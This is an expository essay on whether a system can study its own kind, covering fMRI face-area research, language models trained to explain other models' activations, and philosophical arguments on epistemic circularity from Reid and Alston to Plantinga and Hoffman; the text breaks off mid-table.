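# Can a system study the kind of system it is? Self-reference in brains, science and language models

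## What it means for a system to study its own kind

Research is self-referential when a system studies itself or another system built like it. Neuroscientists use their brains to study brains, and psychologists reason about human reasoning. In recent years, engineers have also begun using language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to explain how language models work. Philosophers and scientists have long suspected that self-reference limits what anyone can find out, or even makes the findings worthless, but they have given quite different reasons. To help sort those reasons, this report uses "observer" for the system that does the studying, whether a person, a group of people or a model, and "target" for the system being studied.

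### A brain scan and a question about a network

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher wanted to know whether the human brain has a part that specialises in recognising faces. One reason to suspect so was prosopagnosia, a condition in which a stroke or injury in one small area can leave a person unable to recognise faces but otherwise normal. Kanwisher used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a stand-in for the activity of nerve cells. She was her own first subject, as she recalled in a talk broadcast on the American radio programme TED Radio Hour. *The Fusiform Face Area* (Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun, 1997) then reported that in 12 of 15 people, an area in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active when they looked at faces than when they looked at assorted common objects.

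This is ordinary laboratory work, but it involves self-reference in at least two ways. Whoever chose the pictures had to tell faces from objects, using the ability under investigation. And when Kanwisher examined her own scan, she interpreted it with the same brain that the scan showed.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) put a comparable question to a language model. They trained one model, the explainer, to describe what kind of text activates individual features, which are small parts of the network, in the publicly available model Llama-3.1-8B. The explainer described one feature as responding to "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". A public catalogue entry, written by a language model, said the same feature responded to technical terms about computing. Another language model, used as an automatic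 grader, compared the two descriptions and gave the explainer a score of zero. A person later reviewed a hundred of these failures and found that this feature was active on patterns like "rather than..." and "not...", so the explainer had been right and the catalogue wrong.

### Weights, activations and interpretability

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs again. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition with a very large collection of numbers called weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. A training procedure sets the weights by running the model on text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and adjusting them slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more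 likely. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further on a narrower task, which engineers call fine-tuning. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out at the start of its survey of the field.

Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes on a given input, so they change from one text to the next, while the weights stay fixed. Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers. Between layers, each token has a list of 4,096 activations, and each layer adds its results to those numbers before the next layer uses them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research announcement from the company that develops Claude, likens activations to neural activity in the human brain. By the same loose analogy, the weights would correspond to the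 brain's wiring.

A single number in the list seldom means anything by itself, since the individual units of a network often respond to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers therefore look for directions: fixed patterns across the whole list. If *h* is the list of activations at some token and *v* is a direction, the activity of that direction is the sum

*h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*₄₀₉₆*v*₄₀₉₆,

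which is large when the activations resemble the pattern. Suppose that a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". Then "city names" is a reasonable description of it. The feature in the example above was a direction of this sort, and the researchers passed it to the explainer as a list of numbers, in the place where the network would normally receive a word.

Interpretability research tries to find out what models have learned and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability studies their weights and activations, and Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that also tests causes by intervening. In activation patching, for instance, a researcher runs a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaces some of the activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and checks whether the answer switches from France to Italy. If it does, the replaced activations carried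 information the answer depended on.

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation, alter one of them and run the same text again. No neuroscientist can do this to a brain with anything like the same freedom. The recorded numbers can still be hard to understand, and Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, because an experiment may find one route to an answer and miss others that contribute to it. But the difference in access matters for nearly every comparison between brains and models, because some of the difficulty people have in studying themselves comes from a lack of access.

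### Three situations

An observer that studies its own kind examines a different system that is built like it. Most neuroscience works this way, as when Kanwisher looks at a volunteer's brain scan. A general conclusion about human brains also applies to the neuroscientist's own brain, but she does not have to inspect it to reach that conclusion.

Systems can be built alike to different degrees. Human brains share a plan but differ in detail, so the 1997 team located the face area separately in each person before testing it further. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) attributes the 1997 paper's influence more to the method it promoted than to its findings. With models, experimenters can choose the degree of likeness. Li and colleagues tried explainers that ranged from a copy of the target, through an earlier model with the same architecture, to a model from a different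 family.

An observer can also study itself through records of its past states. Examples include Kanwisher reading her own scan after the session, a person reading an old diary, and a model receiving a log of activations from one of its earlier runs. The record is outside the system that produced it, so it doesn't change while the observer examines it, and a colleague can look at the same record and disagree with the observer's interpretation.

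Studying oneself live means studying one's present state. People do this constantly in small ways. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a paper on whether models can control their own internal states, gives the example that you know whether you are hungry without having to watch your own behaviour. The closest equivalent for a model is an experiment by the researcher Jack Lindsey, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). During an otherwise simple query, he added the pattern associated with writing in capital letters to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In at least some trials, the model sensibly described the planted concept. Ordinarily nobody else can check an observer's report on its own state, but Lindsey could check the model's reply because he had added the pattern himself.

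Because a model can be copied, it can be hard to say whether it is studying itself or a close relative. Li and colleagues describe models as explaining themselves, but they train only the explainer and keep the target fixed, so the two end up with different weights. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. Anthropic's method uses three copies of one model. A frozen copy supplies an activation, a second copy turns it into text, and a third tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the text's score. Training changes the second and third copies. If all the copies count as one system, both projects are cases of a system studying itself from records. The stricter reading, that in both projects a model studies a close relative, seems safer because training gives the observer abilities that the target lacks.

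The saying that the eye cannot see itself is a poor guide because it ignores all of these distinctions. Scientists still use similar images. Battaglia, Servajean and Friston (2025), in *The paradox of the self-studying brain*, write of a yardstick that cannot measure its own length and a light that cannot illuminate itself. An eye can see another eye, and it can see itself in a photograph, which is a record, or in a mirror, which shows it as it is now. It cannot point its lens at itself without some such help, but that limit comes from the geometry of eyes. To extend the argument to brains or models, one would have to show that they have no equivalent of a mirror, camera or second eye, and for most of neuroscience this is plainly false.

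A person with a clouded lens can see their eye in a mirror, but they see it through that same lens. The defect in the eye they are examining is also a defect in the instrument they are using.

### Three worries

One worry is that the faculties the observer relies on to reach its conclusions are faulty. In a person, these are perception, memory and reasoning, and in a model, they are whatever its training has put in their place. A fault in them could also spoil the study of volcanoes. But brain science is peculiar in that the faculties are also its topic, so the observer may have to rely on the thing it is trying to test.

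A different worry is that an observer might make no mistakes and still lack the capacity to study a system like itself, just as a notebook can be too small for a long list. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued along these lines that a brain is too complex to explain itself in full detail.

The last one is shared error, where observer and target make the same mistake because they are built or trained alike. Suppose one model grades another's answers to yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong about one question in ten. If their errors are independent, the grader will approve about a tenth of the target's mistakes, but if the errors coincide completely, it will approve all of them, even though the grader is equally accurate in both cases.

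That makes shared error easy to confuse with faulty faculties, though one can occur without the other. A neuroscientist with prosopagnosia who studied face recognition in other people would have a fault that her subjects did not share, and she would have a good chance of noticing the difference. The wrong catalogue entry in Li and colleagues' study was not a shared error either, because one language model mislabelled the feature and another described it correctly. A person could therefore investigate the disagreement. If both models had produced the same wrong label, the automatic grader would have recorded a success, and a person who reviewed only the failures would never have seen the error.

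Each worry takes a different form in each situation, as the table sets out.

| Worry | Studying another system of one's own kind | Studying oneself from records | Studying oneself live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty faculties | Can the observer read the scan or the activations correctly, if it reads them with faculties like those under study? | Could the fault that shaped the record also distort the reading of it? | Does the observer have any reliable way of inspecting its present state, and how could anyone check? |
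| Lack of capacity | Can a system grasp another system as complex as itself? | Does it help to store the record outside and read it piece by piece? | Can a system represent its whole state while the act of representing changes that state? |
| Shared error | Do two systems built alike overlook the same things? | Will the observer repeat the mistake that the record contains? | If only one system is involved, could a mistake ever show up as a disagreement? |

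An answer in one cell does not settle the others. If someone proved that no system can represent the whole of its own present state, a neuroscientist could accept the proof and keep scanning volunteers, because her work doesn't require capturing a whole brain state or studying her own brain. Similarly, good evidence that models can describe activations recorded from a near-copy would not establish whether any model can report on its own activations as it runs.

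## Why every observation presupposes that the observer's faculties work

Philosophers worried about faulty faculties long before anyone could scan a brain. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every observation reaches the observer through faculties such as perception, memory and reasoning.
2. An observation supports a conclusion only if those faculties are reliable.
3. Any evidence that the faculties are reliable is a further observation.
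4. That observation also reaches the observer through the faculties, so it supports their reliability only if they are reliable already.

The second step can mean two things. On a weak reading, the observer's faculties must be reliable, whether or not anyone has checked. On a strong reading, she must also have good reason to think they are reliable before she draws any conclusion. The strong reading would prevent inquiry from starting, because checking her faculties would itself require observations she could not yet rely on. The weak reading lets her begin, but she may be unable to tell whether her faculties are reliable. Much of the debate is about which reading to accept.

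### Reid's witness and Alston's goldfinch

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it absurd to try to prove by reasoning that reasoning is trustworthy. The encyclopedia entry *Epistemology, Circularity in* recounts his comparison to asking a man whose honesty is in doubt to vouch for himself. Reid did not conclude that people should stop trusting their faculties. The entry notes that a later philosopher, Roderick Chisholm, counted him among those who hold that people know pretty much what they ordinarily think they know, and who reject any philosophical test that implies otherwise.

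The American philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, took up Reid's question and asked how far the difficulty extends. He uses a modest standard of reliability: a faculty is reliable if it tends to produce mostly true beliefs in the kinds of situation people normally face. It need not work in a world run by a deceiving demon.

Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Alston wants to check. If he looks for himself, he relies on his own sight. If he sets up a camera, somebody has to look at the photograph, and if a second instrument reads the photograph, somebody has to read that instrument. Alston also imagines a science of ecology so exact that it could infer the bird from other facts, much as astronomers located Neptune before anyone had seen it. People would still have needed their senses to develop that science and gather those facts.

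Less direct arguments have the same problem. People who trust their senses make successful predictions, gain some control over events, and mostly agree with one another about what is in front of them, which would be surprising if the senses were unreliable. But we have to use our senses to find out whether a prediction came true or whether other people agree with us.

Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Someone might still show that perception is reliable with an argument that uses no observations, as Descartes tried to do.

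Whether a source is basic depends on how broadly one defines it. Perception as a whole may be basic, but the ability to recognise faces almost certainly isn't, because a person can check it against voices, names or fingerprints. Most brain research concerns narrower abilities like this one. Alston grants that perhaps any single assumption can be successfully defended, as long as nobody tries to defend all of them at once.

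Alston calls this kind of circularity epistemic, which means supporting the reliability of a faculty with evidence that the same faculty supplied. It differs from logical circularity, in which an argument's conclusion appears among its premises, as in "*p*, therefore *p*". Suppose someone has a long list of entries such as "at noon she formed the belief that there was a tree in front of her, and there was a tree in front of her", finds that 97% of the beliefs are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. That conclusion appears nowhere on the list, so the argument isn't logically circular. It is epistemically circular because human beings can find out about the trees only by perceiving them. A creature with some other access to trees could use the same list without any circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* credits Alston with being the first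 to use the term in this sense.

### A test that cannot fail

A clear example of what can go wrong is Jonathan Vogel's (2000) case of Roxanne, a driver who reads her gauge to find out how much fuel she has. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to believe either that it works or that it doesn't. *Tell me you love me* (Titelbaum, 2010) examines the case in detail.

One morning the gauge reads "full", and Roxanne concludes that the tank is full. Because this matches the reading, she also concludes that the gauge was right that morning. She does this every day for weeks, records a success each time, and infers that the gauge is reliable. She never looks in the tank. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

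Vogel aimed the case at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. On this theory, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified because the gauge is reliable, and her beliefs about the dial are justified because her eyesight is good. From these beliefs she can conclude by simple inference that the gauge is reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that she has justified her trust in it. Altschul (2012) remarks in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem* that most of us feel this is too easy.

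Stewart Cohen argued that the problem arises for reliabilism and for any other theory that lets a source justify a person's beliefs before the person has justification for thinking the source reliable. He would require that justification to come first, and he holds that people have it for perception independently of experience. But it is hard to see how anyone could learn by reflection alone that human eyes work well. Altschul objects that such a requirement over-intellectualises knowledge. A toddler who sees a ball roll under the sofa presumably knows where it is without having any opinion about the reliability of eyesight.

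Titelbaum locates the problem in Roxanne's procedure. If she could gain justification this way, she would have what he calls a no-lose investigation, which can justify a claim but cannot undermine it. Had the gauge been stuck on "full", she would have followed the same steps and reached the same conclusion. Titelbaum suggests that a theory of knowledge should not permit such investigations.

If each belief on Alston's list had been checked only against itself, the success rate would have been 100%. A rate of 97% is possible only if each belief was checked against something that could contradict it, such as a second look or another person's report. The list can therefore be circular in Alston's sense and still be a test that perception might have failed.

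### Three checks on one faculty

Suppose an observer judges whether two photographs show the same person. She is right either 95% of the time or 50% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin, and she wants to check which. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result of a check favors one possibility over the other. It is the probability of that result if she is right 95% of the time, divided by its probability if she is right 50% of the time. A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally likely either way, so it should not change her opinion.

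She first follows Roxanne's procedure and compares the answers in her notebook with a photocopy of the notebook. They match, as they would have however bad her judgement was. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for each answer, and it remains 1 after ten answers or ten thousand.

Next she uses an independent instrument, say a face-matching program that is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes have nothing to do with hers. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If she is right 95% of the time, the chance of agreement on any one pair of photographs is

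0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86,

and if she is guessing, it is

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50.

Ten agreements in a row give a likelihood ratio of (0.86/0.50)¹⁰, or about 227. If she had thought the two possibilities equally likely, she should now be more than 99% sure that her judgement is good. The test could also have counted against her, since agreeing with the program on only five of the ten pairs would have favoured guessing by about 39 to 1.

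She does not need to know beforehand that the program is right 90% of the time. Suppose the program may also be guessing. If either of them is guessing, the chance that they agree is 0.50, so ten agreements favour the hypothesis that both are good over each alternative by the same 227 to 1. Two unproven sources can therefore support each other, but only if their mistakes are independent. If the program's designers had trained it on her past answers, agreement would mean very little.

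When questions have only two answers, two sources can also agree often because both are nearly always wrong. If she were right just 5% of the time and the program 10%, they would again agree on 86% of the pairs. This is less likely with many possible answers, since two bad sources would seldom give the same wrong answer unless something pushed them both towards it.

Finally, she can judge the photographs again after she has forgotten her first answers. If her mistakes are random, her two answers to a photograph agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 when she is good and 0.50 when she is guessing. Ten agreements are then about 377 times as likely if she is good as if she is guessing, which is a higher ratio than the program gave. But if she has been going by hairstyle, and hairstyle gives the right answer half the time, she will repeat every mistake and her two sets of answers will match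 perfectly. She is then about 2.7 times as likely to agree with herself ten times in a row as a good judge who makes random mistakes.

| Check | Chance of agreement if right 95% of the time | Chance of agreement if right 50% of the time | Likelihood ratio after ten agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers against themselves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent instrument, right 90% of the time | 0.86 | 0.50 | about 227 |
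| Fresh answers, random mistakes | 0.905 | 0.50 | about 377 |
| Fresh answers, every mistake repeated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An observer can therefore discover some of her own faults without outside help, especially those that make her contradict herself. But she cannot verify her faculties as a whole. If an error affected every check in the same way, the checks would agree as much as if her faculties worked perfectly, and she also relies on her reasoning to calculate the ratios.

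### Knowing without proving

If no check can certify everything, nobody can satisfy the strong reading of the second step. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject it. Bergmann, in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, defines internalism as the view that a belief is justified only if the person holding it is aware of what supports it. Externalists such as Bergmann drop that condition, so a belief can be justified by facts the believer has never examined, such as the fact that her eyes work properly.

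Alston answers the circle with a similar move. He proposes that if it looks to you as though there is a tree, and you have no strong reason for doubt, you are justified in believing that there is a tree, even if you have no justified belief that sight is reliable. You can therefore be justified in believing every entry on the list of successes and can infer from them that perception is reliable. Although you relied on perception in practice throughout, its reliability was not one of your premises.

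Alston defends the proposal with a regress argument. Suppose sensory experience could justify a belief only if you also had a justified belief that experience is reliable. Stopping there would be arbitrary, because the combination of experience and that belief is just another condition, and you could equally be asked for a justified belief that *this* condition leads to truth, and so on forever. If the demands can stop at some point, Alston sees no reason why they shouldn't stop at the beginning, with experience alone. This seems to me the best argument against the strong reading, since anyone who insists on that reading has to explain how a belief could ever become justified.

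Alston concedes that a circular argument cannot persuade someone who doubts her senses in practice as well as in theory, because she will not accept its premises. It can help someone who still relies on her senses but wonders whether doing so is rational. He argues that nobody can have a fully reflective justification, with a separate argument for every premise and every principle. Anyone who tries to produce one soon needs the claim she set out to establish.

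The sceptic replies that this shows only that perceptual beliefs can support the reliability of perception if perception is reliable. A reader of tea leaves could make the same claim for tea leaves, and could work through her own list of successes in the same way. The philosopher Patrick Bondy also regards epistemic circularity as bad and argues that Alston's and Bergmann's defences face important difficulties.

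I think the externalists are right that an observer whose judgement of photographs is 95% accurate may know who is in them even if she has never tested herself, but the sceptic is also right that this gives her no way to tell whether she is the accurate observer or the one who goes by hairstyle. Under externalism, she can start work without first showing that she is reliable. It would still be a mistake to count the mere match between her answers and her own notebook as evidence that she is. Alston's defence does little to rule out that mistake, because it addresses only whether circularity prevents justification.

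### Sosa's two grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa tries to meet more of the sceptic's demand. He distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is a true belief that a person owes to a competent faculty. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's faculties and of why they can be trusted. A toddler has animal knowledge, and someone who also understands how the eye forms an image, and in what light vision tends to be unreliable, has made some progress towards reflective knowledge.

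The obvious objection is that she used her eyes and reason to build this coherent view. Sosa accepts that this is circular but denies that the circularity is vicious. The sceptic can answer that a view can be coherent without being true, as a well-constructed novel can.

The value of coherence depends on whether it could have failed, and in the case of vision it sometimes did. By looking carefully, people discovered that each eye has a blind spot, and that two lines can look unequal when a ruler shows they are the same length. The resulting account of vision includes failures that nobody had noticed, so it does more than confirm that vision works. But an error that affected the eyes, the ruler and the reasoning in the same way could have produced an equally coherent account. Reflective knowledge improves on animal knowledge, but it isn't an assessment of our faculties from outside them, so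 it won't satisfy a sceptic who asks for one.

### Yudkowsky's reflective loops

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, asks whether he should trust his brain. He accepts from the start that he can't assess it from outside, because he has nothing else to examine it with. He answers that obviously he shouldn't trust it completely, because it doesn't always work, and then treats which problems it handles well as an ordinary question. Natural selection gives him specific reasons for doubt, since it shaped brains for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. It also gives him some reason for confidence, since it would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at reasoning.

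This looks like the circular reasoning that Yudkowsky would reject in anyone else, so he needs to distinguish the two. He imagines a sheet of paper with two claims written on it, that everything on the paper is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first claim supports both, but there is no plausible explanation of how the words came to match the facts. There is such an explanation for an evolved brain that has learned from experience. He calls self-supporting reasoning of this second kind a reflective loop.

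The sceptic will point out that biologists reached their account of evolution by assuming that the past is a guide to the future. A harder objection comes from Yudkowsky's own example of possible minds that expect every pattern to break. When asked why they keep using a rule that has never worked, they reply that it has never worked *before*, which by their standards is an excellent reason to keep using it. Their rule justifies itself as well as ours does. Yudkowsky could answer that natural selection would have removed such minds, but they would see no reason to accept the evidence for that.

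More data could not settle the dispute either, because what the data support depends on one's starting assumptions. Yudkowsky gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If we assume that the proportion of red was fixed at random beforehand, with every value equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If we assume that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red.

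Yudkowsky accepts that no argument can start from nothing or persuade a rock. His essay is better read as advice than as a proof. He advises examining every assumption and changing any principle that fails by one's own standards. This resembles the philosopher Otto Neurath's image, later used by W. V. Quine, of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb established related mathematical results about what formal systems can prove about themselves.

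The advice is good only if the examination can turn out badly. Someone who says she has reflected on her principles, but would have approved them whatever she found, has conducted one of Titelbaum's no-lose investigations. Yudkowsky anticipates something like this. He admits that a determined person could call a scrap of paper reading "Trust me" a reflective loop, but he thinks people can usually tell the difference by using common sense. A better safeguard is to say beforehand what finding would count against the principle.

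### How wrong can you think you are?

An observer who examines her own faculties could in principle conclude that they are worse than useless. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth particularly well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to get things wrong. The two discoveries call for very different responses.

If the observer learns that she has been guessing about the photographs, she can stop relying on her impressions. If she learns that she is right only 5% of the time, she can reverse each answer and be right 95% of the time. But this works only if the fault is confined to her first impressions and some other part of her judgement can do the reversing. If she learns instead that her *final* opinion will be wrong, even after every correction she can think of, reversing it doesn't help, because the reversed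 opinion becomes her final one and what she learned applies to it too.

Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably take herself to be about a given subject. In the simplest case, if she is 80% confident that it will rain, and knows that she is, she must think there is a 20% chance that her belief is false. She cannot also think it probably false, because she would then be less than 50% confident of rain and would no longer believe that it will rain. Similarly, if she is 95% confident of each of a hundred conclusions, she must expect about five of them to be false, without being able to say which, but she cannot coherently expect sixty to be.

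A thought experiment that goes back to Earl Conee, and that Raleigh discusses in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, takes the idea further. A device makes people believe that their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in that state. A neurologist who has seen it work many times is now wearing it. If she believes that her brain is in the state, she is wrong. If she doesn't believe it, then it is true, and she can work that out, but accepting the conclusion makes it false. Conee thought that she should suspend judgement and decline to draw the obvious inference. Roy Sorensen thought this was poor reasoning and argued that she should refuse to believe that the device is working on her, however strong the evidence. Raleigh replies that this response is not always available, because certain thoughts about one's own present state of mind create a similar dilemma without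 any device, and the person thinking them can deduce that she is in it.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, doubts that these results apply to real people, and describes cases in which someone becomes more rational by regarding herself as an anti-expert. That seems plausible, since people often don't know exactly what they believe and can't drop a belief at will. For example, a man may be convinced that his colleagues dislike him, although he has been wrong about this in every job he has had. As long as he can't shake the conviction, he may do well to think "I am probably wrong about this." The two attitudes conflict, but he is better off with both than with the conviction alone.

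## Theories of the brain that undermine the observations behind them

The man who distrusts his own conviction about his colleagues has other evidence, because he remembers the earlier jobs in which he was wrong. Theories about perception or the brain sometimes leave people with less evidence. A theory is self-undermining if it implies that observers should not trust the kind of observations that support it. Such a theory could still be true, but anyone who believes it needs better grounds than those observations.

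### A brain inside its own picture

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer held that the world we perceive is a representation, which exists only for a subject who perceives it. He also described this world as something the brain produces. But brains are themselves part of the perceived world. The brain would therefore have to come before the representation, as its producer, and also after it, as one of its parts. The historian of philosophy Eduard Zeller pressed this objection, and *The Problem of Intelect-Brain Relation in Schopenhauer's Work* calls the puzzle "Zeller's paradox". Birnbacher (2005) traces it to two views that Schopenhauer never reconciled, an idealist view that consciousness constructs the empirical world and a materialist view that the brain does.

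In section 15 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche used the circle to argue against people who think the external world is the work of our sense organs. Our bodies are part of the external world, and our organs are part of our bodies, so the organs would be their own work. If nothing can cause itself, this is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving an absurdity from it. Nietzsche nevertheless put a question mark after his conclusion that the external world is not the work of our organs.

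He was right to hesitate, because the argument works only if "external world" means the same thing throughout. When Kanwisher looked at her own scan, her brain produced her experience of the picture, and the picture showed her brain, but her brain did not produce itself. *Das Gehirnparadox* resolves Schopenhauer's version similarly, by treating the brain that anatomists see as the appearance of something else, which is the real basis of consciousness and produces experience.

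That removes the contradiction but leaves a problem about evidence. The evidence that brains produce experience comes from anatomy and physiology, which study brains as they appear. If appearances reveal nothing about what lies behind them, no experiment on a brain can show what produces experience. If they reveal something, perception is a partly reliable guide to a world that the brain did not make, which is roughly what a realist believes.

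### Russell on grass and stones

Most people start out as naive realists, who think that things are as they seem: grass is green, stones are hard and snow is cold. Bertrand Russell wrote in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) that, according to physics, someone who seems to be observing a stone is really observing the stone's effects on himself. "Naive realism leads to physics," he wrote, "and physics, if true, shows that naive realism is false." He concluded that naive realism is false, since its truth would imply its falsehood.

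If "leads to" means "logically implies", the argument is valid and there is no paradox, because a claim that implies its own negation is false. But *What Does Russell's Argument against Naive Realism Prove?* (Keller and Westphal, 2015) agrees with an earlier critic that the phrase is ambiguous. It may mean only that people who trusted their eyes went on to develop physics, as people who believed in astrology helped to develop astronomy. Keller and Westphal also think that physics presupposes naive realism. If so, physics implies both naive realism and its negation, and Russell's style of reasoning would show that physics is false.

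Whether physics presupposes naive realism depends on what naive realism claims. Stubenberg (2024), in *The Place of Naïve Realism in Russell's Changing Accounts of Perception*, quotes a later definition of Russell's, on which naive realism "identifies my percepts with physical things". To read a thermometer, a physicist needs only that the height of the column she seems to see varies with the height of the column in the tube. It can do so even if her experience of the column is only a distant effect of it. Physics can therefore refute the identity and keep the correlation. On this reading, which seems the better one, Russell's argument is an ordinary reductio of naive realism and does not show that science contradicts itself.

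### Some outputs or all of them

The thermometer example suggests a test for other cases, which is whether a theory discredits all the outputs of a faculty or only some. A theory that discredits only some can still draw support from the rest. For example, a psychologist who uses a ruler to show that equal lines can look unequal discredits some visual judgements, but she can still rely on others, including her readings of the ruler. If she claimed that no visual judgement is ever better than chance, her claim would also cover those readings, so she could not offer them or any other visual judgement as evidence.

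Other faculties may still help; touch and hearing, for example, could show someone that her eyesight had failed completely. There is also an exception, which Elga (2025) illustrates in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* with an imaginary drug. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, then read on the label that it contains "Labelscramble (50mg)", a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you trust your reading, you should believe the label, but then you have no reason to trust your reading, so no stable view seems available.

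But you do, because what you seem to see is also an event that needs an explanation. Let us say that you gave Labelscramble a 1% chance beforehand, that the drug produces this exact text once in 10,000 hallucinations, and that without the drug you would seem to see such a text once in a billion cases. The odds that you took it are now

(0.01/0.99) × (10⁻⁴/10⁻⁹) ≈ 1,010 to 1.

You should be nearly certain that you took Labelscramble, even though you no longer trust your ability to read labels. A faculty's output can therefore be evidence both that the faculty is unreliable and that it happened to be right this time. This conclusion depends on the probabilities. If the drug made people see a hundred random characters, which would almost always be gibberish, a legible label would be strong evidence that you had *not* taken it.

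Elga's case shows that the test is too strict if it concerns only outputs that we believe, because an output that we no longer believe can still be evidence. But to use it as evidence, you had to remember which pill you took and judge how often drugs and printers produce such labels. If a theory also discredited your memory and reasoning, you could not say what the evidence supported.

### Plantinga and the tiger

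The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga first published his evolutionary argument against naturalism, which he defines as the view that there is no God or anything like God, in 1993. He argues against accepting both evolution and naturalism, not against the theory of evolution itself.

Plantinga argues that the probability that human cognitive faculties are reliable, given naturalism and evolution, is low, or at least that nobody can say what it is. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce. It favours true beliefs only if they improve that behaviour, and Plantinga thinks they might not. A belief might move the body through its physical properties, while its content makes no difference. Or the content might matter, but false beliefs might work just as well. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who wants to pet a tiger and survives because he falsely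 believes that the best way to pet it is to run away from it.

Someone who accepts *N* and *E* and sees this has a reason to doubt *R*. But she formed her beliefs in *N* and *E* with those same faculties, so she has the same reason to doubt them. She cannot restore her confidence by testing her faculties, because of the circle that Alston described. Plantinga compares her to someone who learns that he has taken a drug that ruins most people's reasoning, and who then tries to use his own reasoning to conclude that he is one of the few it doesn't affect.

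This theory discredits all outputs of all faculties, so the argument has force if the probability really is low. The weak point is the probability. In a later version, Plantinga supposes that each belief has an even chance of being true and that beliefs are independent, which puts the chance that at least three quarters of 1,000 beliefs are true below 10⁻⁵⁸. But a creature's beliefs about tigers, cliffs and berries are not independent in this way, because they come from the same eyes and the same habits of inference. A mechanism that gets one of them right by tracking the surroundings will tend to get others right too. Paul's combination of wish and belief saves him from the tiger, but he would need a different lucky combination for each new danger.

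The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober added in 1998 that selection can act only on variants that actually occur. Describing a mind whose errors always cancel out does not show that any of our ancestors competed with one. Plantinga can reply with more systematic errors. A tribe might think that everything is a witch, and believe "that witch will eat me" where we believe "that tiger will eat me". Every such belief is false, strictly speaking, yet the tribe acts as sensibly as we do. But its members are still right about which things are dangerous and where they are. A biologist from this tribe could collect good evidence for evolution, even though she would repeat the same mistake throughout her notes. The example therefore gives a naturalist a reason to distrust some parts of her beliefs, but it does not support the general doubt that Plantinga's argument needs.

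Plantinga's own position may look no better, since a theist who trusts her faculties because God designed them has used those faculties to reach her belief in God. He can answer that she never had a reason to doubt them, so she does not need an argument to restore her trust. The dispute then depends on whether the naturalist has a reason to doubt his own faculties. Biologists have found plenty of grounds to distrust human reasoning about large numbers or remote risks, but these findings concern particular abilities, and people made them using other abilities that the findings do not cast doubt on.

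### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a narrower and more mathematical claim than Plantinga. In his interface theory, perception is like a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file is neither, and the icon is useful because it hides the circuits. Hoffman thinks snakes and apples are likewise icons that guide behaviour without resembling whatever is really there. He adds, in *Objects of consciousness*, that we should take our perceptions seriously but not literally, so someone who sees a cobra should still avoid it.

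His main support is the "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem, which he, Chetan Prakash and colleagues published in full in 2021. In it, two imaginary animals compete for territories. Both receive the same sensory signals, and each signal is compatible with several states of the world. The "truth" animal works out which state is most probable given the signal and values the territory as if that state were certain. The "fitness" animal averages the payoff over all the states, weighting each by its probability. *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) notes that the payoff function and the link between world and signal both stay fixed.

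The animals differ in a simple example where both need salt. The payoff is 6 for three grams, 8 for four and 10 for five, but zero for eight or more, which is poisonous.

| Territory | What the signal leaves open | Value to the "truth" animal | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 g (40%), 8 g (30%), 9 g (30%) | 10 | 4.0 |
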